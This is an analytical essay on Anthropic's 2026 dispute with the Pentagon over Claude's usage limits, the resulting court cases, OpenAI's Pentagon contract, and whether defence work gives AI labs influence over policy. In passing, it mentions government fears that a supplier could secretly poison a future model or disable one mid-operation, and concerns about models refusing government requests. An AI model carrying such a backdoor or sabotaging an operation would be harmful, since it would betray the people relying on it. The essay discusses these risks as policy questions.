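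In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing how to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" term, which would let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the demand general policy. In a memorandum promising "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

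Dario Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from 4 December to 4 March. The emails became public at the end of June through one of the lawsuits. Constantin (2026) concluded from them in *Anthropic* that the fight was over whether a lab can forbid the military from using its AI in certain ways, not over access to Claude.

On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes new things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency may lawfully hold millions of records about Americans that it has never had the staff to read and connect. With a model, it could do so without any change in the law. A promise to obey the law doesn't help if the law has fallen behind. On weapons, Amodei objected that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for the job, given the harm a mistake could do, and that problem remains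 even when the use is legal.

On 15 January Amodei wrote that these proposals came from how "these particular models behave" and that Anthropic wasn't "second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic gave the court another reason, that dropping the limits would betray its founders' purpose in starting the company. Improvements in the models weaken the objection about weapons but strengthen the one about surveillance.

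Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". He wanted only the law, and not a supplier's judgement, to set limits. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at the first meeting on the subject, on 4 December, that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael took the offer as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

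### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would issue a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which excludes the product from them, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats Claude as dangerous and the second treats it as essential.

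Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and barred companies that do business with the US military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

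Michael finished a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, one working day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March and Anthropic received it on 4 March. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's chronology, dates that order 6 March.

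On 2 March, Michael's memo called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March, after the designation had been signed, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

Anthropic also still wanted the deal. On 5 March Amodei published a statement, quoted at length in Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026). He described recent talks as productive, said Anthropic was looking for ways to serve the department within "our two narrow exceptions", and listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the work it was proud of. He also apologised for a leaked internal memo calling OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". Techdirt reads the statement as grovelling under duress, but one would also expect it from a supplier that wanted to keep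 its customer. Anthropic had dropped most of its restrictions, offered a route to exceptions, and exchanged drafts until the last day. It had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if they couldn't agree.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. One case went to Lin in San Francisco and the other directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to do the same. The appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI purchases during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

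Lin decided most of her case in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. To decide the free speech claim, she asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment, and whether the government would have done the same without them. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years, and nobody in the record had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memo, Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic to make an example of it.

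Lin also found no basis for Michael's main concern in the memo, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Once the military has installed a model on its systems, Anthropic can't reach it, alter it or shut it down, and the government didn't dispute this. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Lin answered that many suppliers could do that, and that the department tests each new version of Claude and decides when to install it. She read the law as aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, which doesn't describe a company that openly insists on contract terms.

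The department had also skipped steps that the law and its own rules require. Hegseth never explained why milder measures wouldn't work. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by the other law, a 2018 statute on supply chain security. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an ongoing overseas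 operation. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, not because Anthropic favoured more AI regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail.

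The incidents look minor in Lin's account. The refusals she describes affected the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military dispute began when an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking with a software vendor, questioned a use of Claude. Amodei then assured the department that the company had no objection.

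But the majority's worry applies even if Anthropic acts in good faith, because labs train their models to refuse some requests and can't predict every refusal. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, raised the possibility of restrictions inside the software "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei can't easily dismiss this, because he argues for pacing on the grounds that developers don't yet understand or control their models well enough. But the problem affects every lab, which weakens the Pentagon's position. Its lawyers conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

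Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that she read the 2018 law narrowly, as covering suppliers who might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. In her view, the law's history concerns hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Lin had made much the same argument about the older law. Henderson and Lin seem to have the stronger argument about sabotage, since a supplier that announces in advance what it won't allow is doing the opposite. The majority is more persuasive on the narrower point that a military has good reason not to rely on such a supplier.

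On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

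Anthropic's loss in Washington stands despite its win in San Francisco. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's San Francisco ruling blocks the wider measures, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with the company.

### The case against a supplier's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His language was overheated, but the argument behind it is serious. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not a company's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, makes the argument well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but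 can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

The objection gets stronger in practice, because somebody has to decide whether a particular search counts as "mass surveillance", or whether a drone that a human supervises loosely counts as autonomous. If the supplier has a say in that decision, it has some power over the operation, even if it never intends to use that power. A commander can't wait for a company to return a phone call during an attack. And if every supplier wrote its own exceptions, an officer using several models would have to remember which uses each supplier allowed.

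Dependence on a single supplier makes all this worse. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael admitted in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake. If a buyer needs half a year to replace its only supplier, that supplier's limits are much closer to a veto than they would be for a buyer with several suppliers, which can treat one supplier's limit as a gap in a product.

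Anthropic's best reply is that both limits were in the contract from the start, that they restricted two kinds of use rather than any particular mission, and that the Pentagon was free to leave with Anthropic's help. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so military opinion was divided. The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, which Lin said plainly it could do, but not to forbid a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to the military. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that order.

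The veto argument is also weaker against calls to slow AI than against contractual limits on its use. A lab that asks Congress to slow every developer, itself included, leaves the decision to elected officials rather than making it through a contract.

### What the refusal cost

The refusal put at risk Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million. It is a little unclear whether that agreement was cancelled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued before Judge Lin that nobody had yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

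Other losses are better documented. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts about working with it. At least eight civilian agencies ordered staff to stop using its products, most of them within hours of Trump's post.

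The largest figure for the losses is Anthropic's forecast to Lin that, if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. Reuters reports that the company said the designation had already cost it billions, but the evidence in Lin's order supports only the forecast. Lin's injunction suspended most of the measures after a month, and the government cited press reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing.

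Relations with the rest of the government recovered quickly. In April, Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it.

The refusal probably hurt Anthropic much less than it feared. But a signal's credibility depends on the losses the sender expects, and on 26 February Anthropic already knew what Hegseth had threatened. It may also have expected to win in court or gain goodwill from customers and staff, and either would have reduced the losses it expected. Even so, a company that cared only about revenue would have had little reason to take the risk over two uses it couldn't monitor anyway.

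### A signal about uses of AI

The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money to keep Claude away from uses it objects to. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a binding slowdown, because a lab could oppose mass surveillance and still intend to race. Neither limit would have delayed a training run, and Anthropic wanted to keep supplying its models for nearly everything else.

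In the Bayes' rule example, the refusal raised belief from 60% to 90% only because an insincere lab had just a 0.1 chance of refusing. If the chance is really 0.4, because many labs that want to race also have founders or staff who object to surveillance, the refusal raises belief only to about 69%, and the bid for defence work brings it back to 60%. Some of the effect remains because a company that kept one expensive promise seems more likely to keep another.

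The disagreement between the courts also affects how much Anthropic risked with Amodei's September essay. If Lin is right, officials punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dangers of AI, so the company had reason to know that the essay carried a real risk. If Katsas is right, officials punished it for refusing a contract term, and the essay carried about as little risk as the endorsements from rival labs. Lin's finding concerned statements about military uses, though, so even on her view the essay's risk is an inference.

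### How far use limits bind a customer

Anthropic's limits applied for about two years, while the Pentagon depended on Claude and hadn't yet demanded that Anthropic remove them. Nobody outside the government can tell whether users obeyed the limits. When the Pentagon decided they were unacceptable, it started moving its work to other suppliers.

The move took longer than planned. The 180 days ran out at the start of September, and on 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. All the work on Maven, a Palantir system that the military uses for intelligence and targeting, had moved months earlier. Michael said its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. The replacements were evidently good enough to use, though Michael had every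 reason to praise them. Anthropic's limits have no effect on the work these models now do.

The next lab to object will have less leverage. Michael's first priority is now to have several models, so that the department can drop one without much disruption. Constantin also reports that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model the armed forces depend on. Under that rule, a lab can still write a limit into a contract, but it can't enforce it by switching the model off.

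A lab can regain leverage when it has something its rivals lack. Lin cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos while the rest of the department was removing Claude. A military customer puts up with a difficult supplier when that supplier's model is clearly the best, so a lab that cares about limits on how its models are used has a reason to stay ahead of its competitors and not to slow down unless they do.

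## Does national security work give a lab influence over policy?

Supporters of defence work argue that it can give a lab influence over government policy. In the strongest version of their argument, armed forces will use AI whichever labs take part, so a lab that worries about the technology can either leave the work to one that doesn't or do it and use its position to influence policy. Defence officials also have a say whenever a government considers slowing a technology with military value, so a lab that persuades them removes some of the strongest opposition to slowing AI.

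National security work could give a lab influence through access to officials, knowledge of how agencies use AI, a reputation for loyalty that makes its warnings harder to dismiss, and the power to write contract terms that other buyers and labs then copy. Even if the lab gains all four, they might not affect the pace of AI development, because a government can follow a supplier's advice on how to use AI while ignoring its advice on how fast to build it.

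The Pentagon's own policy casts some doubt on this argument. By January 2026, all four labs had held Pentagon agreements for six months. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) quotes Hegseth's strategy memorandum from that month: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". No lab was asking for a slowdown yet, so the memorandum isn't evidence that the labs tried to persuade the Pentagon and failed. But it shows that their own customer held a position close to the opposite of what Amodei argued in September.

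### What access buys

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced an advisory council of 11 national security and policy figures. Its members included two former senators, a former deputy director of the CIA, an acting defence secretary from Trump's first term, and two former heads of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic asked them to help find "high-impact applications", deepen its partnerships with government, and support industry standards that would promote a "race to the top". The standards might eventually affect the pace of AI development, but the other two tasks are business development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as a way to secure Anthropic's place in a rich market, which fits the stated purposes.

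Political scientists have good evidence that resources increase access to policymakers. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had donated to campaigns. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that these people were donors. Those offices made senior policymakers available three to four times as often. The experiment didn't measure whether the meetings changed anybody's vote.

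Evidence on outcomes is less encouraging for a lab that wants new rules. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success, largely because policy usually stayed as it was. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying mostly subsidises legislators who already agree with the lobbyists, by giving them information and labour. On that account, a lab's expertise helps defence officials do more of what they already want, which in 2026 was to adopt AI faster.

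Former officials also become less useful as their contacts leave office. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and two colleagues found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, which suggests that clients were paying for the connection. Anthropic hedged by picking people from both parties, but the council was only six months old when Hegseth issued his ultimatum. The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's two limits on use before the council existed but rejected them afterwards. There is no public sign that any member softened the decision, though members may have tried in private. When Anthropic returned to the White House in April, it had Mythos, a model the government wanted.

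### Expertise and joint testing

Nuclear safeguards support the influence argument better, because each side knew something the other needed. A lab can't easily judge whether its model reveals nuclear weapons secrets, since the people who could recognise them aren't allowed to tell the lab what they are. Anthropic therefore let the Department of Energy's nuclear experts assess its models, and worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on safeguards. This work was voluntary and concerned what users could get out of a model. It created no rule for other labs and gave no agency a say over when Anthropic trained its next model.

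The labs' testing agreements bear more directly on the pace of AI development. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute tested its models' biological, cyber and AI research capabilities. The AI research capabilities matter most here, because Amodei's case for slowing down rests on AI that speeds up AI research, and a government can't limit that until somebody can measure it.

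But the tests gave neither institute the power to delay a model, and US policy was becoming less strict. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, though the joint testing continued. The testing also did not depend on selling to the military, since both institutes belong to civilian departments. Joint testing is therefore a reason to cooperate with governments, but only weak support for taking defence contracts.

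The July 2025 Pentagon agreements did give the labs a direct way to warn the department. Biddle found that the labs were due to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", predicting the dangers of their own coming models. The stated purpose was to help the department "avoid strategic surprise". An officer who learns that the next model will be much better at breaking into networks may worry, but may equally want the model sooner.

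Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Biddle that companies reporting on the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest, and that independent assessors would serve the public better. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objects more broadly that industry leaders have a growing role in policy on buying, testing and overseeing technologies in which they have a financial stake. If that is right, labs do have influence over policy, but in areas where it helps their sales.

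### Does loyalty make a warning more believable?

Calvert's work on biased advisers implies that officials should find a warning from a defence supplier more surprising, and so more persuasive, than one from a habitual critic. By August 2025, Anthropic had established itself as a supplier by building Claude Gov and offering Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Six months later, the administration was calling it "A RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", in a statement quoted in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026). A good reputation with officials is little help to a lab if one disagreement can end it, because the lab's warning would itself be a disagreement.

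OpenAI offers a clearer test of whether this work brings influence, because it had just done the Pentagon a favour by signing its own agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline. When it signed, it asked the department to offer every lab the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman was still pressing for equal terms on 3 March. Hegseth signed the designation that day. If a favoured supplier couldn't obtain this much, it is hard to see how it could obtain a slowdown.

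### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI negotiated the agreement between 25 and 27 February, according to Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts*. It published excerpts the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company signed because the US military needs strong AI models as potential adversaries adopt them, and because it wanted to calm relations between the labs and the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. Altman later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

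OpenAI announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores. The contract language is looser:

- "The Department of War may use the AI System for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety protocols.
- The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Nor may it take other high-stakes decisions that those authorities reserve for a person.
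- Intelligence work must follow the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and existing surveillance law. The department may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

OpenAI relies on more than these words. Its models run only in the cloud, so the department can't install them on a drone. OpenAI controls the "safety stack", the software that screens requests and blocks forbidden ones, and engineers with security clearances work alongside the department. OpenAI also says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms, and that today's surveillance and weapons rules would still apply even if the government later changed them.

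Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) pointed out that the first version covered only "private" information, which left out the location, browsing and financial records that data brokers sell. Anthropic had asked for an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, and the Pentagon had refused.

On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment to its Pentagon contract that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking through commercially acquired personal data. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the system, and it planned a working group with the labs and cloud companies. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to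 address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited a report that the two sides had not formally signed the revision as of 3 March.

This is the clearest case of a lab getting the Pentagon to accept a limit, but OpenAI's standing with officials probably wasn't the reason. Tillipman attributes the amendment to a public backlash, which included an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees and a user boycott. The Pentagon had also just lost its main supplier and needed the replacement deal to last.

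### Do the terms bind?

Lawyers have mostly been sceptical. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, argues that the opening words of the new clause, "consistent with applicable laws", leave the government to interpret its own limits. The word "intentionally" narrows the clause further. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were American, the military bought location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any.

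Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom Mowshowitz quotes, described how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer would get round the amendment. The lawyer could argue that "surveillance" means intercepting communications in the statute the amendment cites, so analysing purchased records wouldn't count. The lawyer could also argue that a single search for everybody who visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York isn't "tracking" or "monitoring", because it doesn't persist. The digital rights group EFF calls such wording "weasel words". But Carson himself thought that, read in good faith, the clause limits something that current law allows, which would make it a real gain.

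If the department broke the terms, OpenAI's remedies would be slow, and it could terminate the agreement only after the misuse had happened. Tillipman adds that the deal may be an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of contract outside the main federal procurement rules. OpenAI would then have only the dispute procedures it negotiated. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI hasn't published the full text.

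So the safety stack matters more than the deal's wording. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, makes the best case for the deal on these grounds. The employee would rather have avoided weapons and spying altogether, but sees a chance to treat mass surveillance as a risk that labs measure and guard against, as they do with bioweapons. Blocking software doesn't have to be perfect to stop surveillance on a mass scale. The post also acknowledges that the weapons limit is a small concession, since using a large cloud model to pilot an armed drone was never realistic.

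Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI presented refusals, monitoring software and on-site engineers as new when Anthropic already had them. Judge Lin later found that Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or stop a forbidden use, which favours OpenAI on this point. But it isn't clear what happens when OpenAI's software blocks something legal. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints", and Altman told staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

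The agreement made few changes to existing policy. The "all lawful purposes" term was already Hegseth's policy, and the weapons clause relies on a Pentagon directive from January 2023. The surveillance amendment may have added a new limit on use. The published terms contain nothing about the pace of AI development.

### Which terms became the norm?

OpenAI hoped that other labs would adopt its terms, but the government's wording spread instead. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", the German broadcaster DW reported. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had proposed similar wording, a licence to use AI "for any lawful Government purpose", along with a ban on refusals based on a contractor's own policies. It issued a revised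 draft on 17 June, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), and Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* lists the licence among the parts the agency reworked.

Congress could set a more durable norm. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. The bill would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law, require ways for operators to intervene, set up a record of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. These provisions govern how AI is used, and the bill also encourages faster use by urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

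The committee's text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and members of both parties had sought the nuclear ban in 2023. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon probably raised interest in the subject, but if so, the company gained influence by refusing in public. By mid-October, the defense authorization bill had passed only the full House and the Senate committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still calling for robust guardrails in the bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

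### Why a replaceable supplier has a weak voice

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) why complaints sometimes work. People unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). Loyalty keeps them from leaving at once, which gives voice time to work. But managers listen partly because they fear people will leave, so voice is weak when leaving wouldn't hurt the organisation.

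Hirschman wrote mainly about customers and members, but his reasoning also applies to suppliers. Suppose the disruption from losing a lab would do the Pentagon 10 units of harm, and accepting the lab's limits would do 4. The Pentagon accepts the limits. If other labs can step in and losing the first one would do only 2 units of harm, the Pentagon refuses, even though the lab's arguments are as good as before.

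Something like this happened to Anthropic. In early March, days after the break, the Pentagon began testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models to see which its 25 "power users" preferred, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work off Claude. OpenAI faces the same pressure. Altman told staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want".

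Labs could recover some leverage by agreeing on common limits, so that the buyer couldn't get looser ones from a competitor. But Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI believed antitrust law barred it from even comparing terms with Anthropic. Each lab negotiated alone, and OpenAI weakened Anthropic's position by signing, whether or not Altman meant to.

Hirschman also observed that organisations can penalise exit, as the supply chain designation did in full view of every other supplier. He also discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their colleagues treated them as official dissenters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount, while the officials could tell themselves they were doing some good. A lab that warns about the pace of AI but delivers each new model on schedule risks ending up in the same role.

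### The customer's influence on the lab

National security customers also influence labs. OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it removed the phrase, well before its Pentagon agreement. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's Claude Gov "refuses less" than the ordinary version. Some of this makes sense, since an intelligence analyst has to be able to ask about weapons. But the lab changed its product for a customer that kept its stated desire for speed despite the lab's calls for caution.

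The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes disputed contract paperwork that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the department removed it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. In the released classified-network contract, the government has blacked out all the text under the same heading as the disputed wording. If OpenAI is right, it had modest influence, since it rejected a clause and still kept the contract.

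Commercial opportunity can also lead a lab to interpret its own limits more loosely. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports that OpenAI joined a team competing in a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. OpenAI's models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI said this complied with its policies, and translating an order is different from choosing a target. But the work is much closer to autonomous weapons than most people would expect from OpenAI's public red line.

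### Would staying out forfeit influence too?

Supporters of defence work reply that a lab which abstains has no say at all, and they are right about contract terms. OpenAI could strike out a clause only because it was negotiating the contract, and Anthropic's refusal drew attention because the company had something to withdraw. Abstaining also leaves the work to competitors who may ask for fewer limits.

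However, if another lab can easily take over the work, taking part changes as little as abstaining does, because the Pentagon can ignore any supplier it can replace. The influence argument applies only to a lab that is hard to replace. Anthropic was hard to replace until early 2026, but the Pentagon now deliberately keeps several suppliers.

A lab that stays out of national security work also loses less influence over the pace of AI development than over how the government uses AI. Without a defence contract, it can still give its models to the testing institutes, lobby Congress, publish its evidence and admit embedded evaluators. These are the channels labs have used to press for slower development. A defence contract might also gain the lab a sympathetic general, but in none of these cases did such a general argue for slower AI.

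## Does national security work weaken a lab's case for restraint?

Critics think national security work weakens a lab's case for restraint, which is a separate question from whether it wins the lab any say over the pace of AI. They have three reasons, which often get mixed up. A lab that tells officials democracies must stay ahead of China gives them a reason not to slow down. A lab that sells to the government may come to depend on fast progress. And a government that finds AI useful in war will want better AI sooner. The argument about China is much stronger than the one about money.

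### Staying ahead of China

Anthropic's argument that America must stay ahead of China predates its call for a slowdown. Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, urged "proactive development efforts" alongside strong export controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), published in The Wall Street Journal. That December, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that the Biden administration hadn't acted decisively or rapidly enough to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI". Anthropic makes the argument most fully in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May that compares two futures. In the better one, Washington tightens export controls, stops Chinese labs from copying what American models can do, and speeds up the adoption of AI across democracies.

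The same paper contains an argument for caution. If Chinese labs catch up, Anthropic expects companies to rush out models with less safety testing and governments to avoid safety rules "for fear of falling behind". A lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic thinks the United States could secure by acting now, would make restraint easier.

Officials can accept Amodei's warning about China and ignore his call for restraint. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent started from the same premise when he ruled out a pause because China wouldn't join one. In a passage of the September essay that Bauschard quotes, Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Officials can therefore quote Amodei to justify rejecting his request. Conservative critics noticed this within days. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) argued that Amodei's own reasoning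 explains why slowing down is nearly impossible, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, used the same premise to argue against the plan.

Anthropic replies that export controls create a lead that democracies can use to work on safety, but the lead is still too short for the slowdown Amodei wants. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models "several months or more" behind America's, and Anthropic's own estimate in May was similar. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research but would slow down only by the size of the lead, so a six-month lead would give him at most half of the shorter period. Anthropic said the United States might have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would be enough. But the disaster that worries Amodei could come within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, so on the company's own estimates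 it may well happen before the United States has that lead.

The lead could grow, because export controls seem to hold Chinese labs back. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. OpenAI is in a weaker position to make this reply because, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), it has stopped supporting export controls.

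A bigger lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself in his essay by warning that AI could escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when discussing China. That is a little unfair, because Amodei says in the same passage that Chinese projects would run alignment risks too. But if nobody can reliably control the most advanced systems, the lead that officials are anxious to keep is worth less.

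Rivalry can be a reason to negotiate. Before a meeting of American and Chinese officials planned for September, the Center for American Progress urged both sides to share their fears of losing control of AI and start discussing how to moderate the speed of development. Smith (2026) writes in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that China would have to be properly scared of AI as well.

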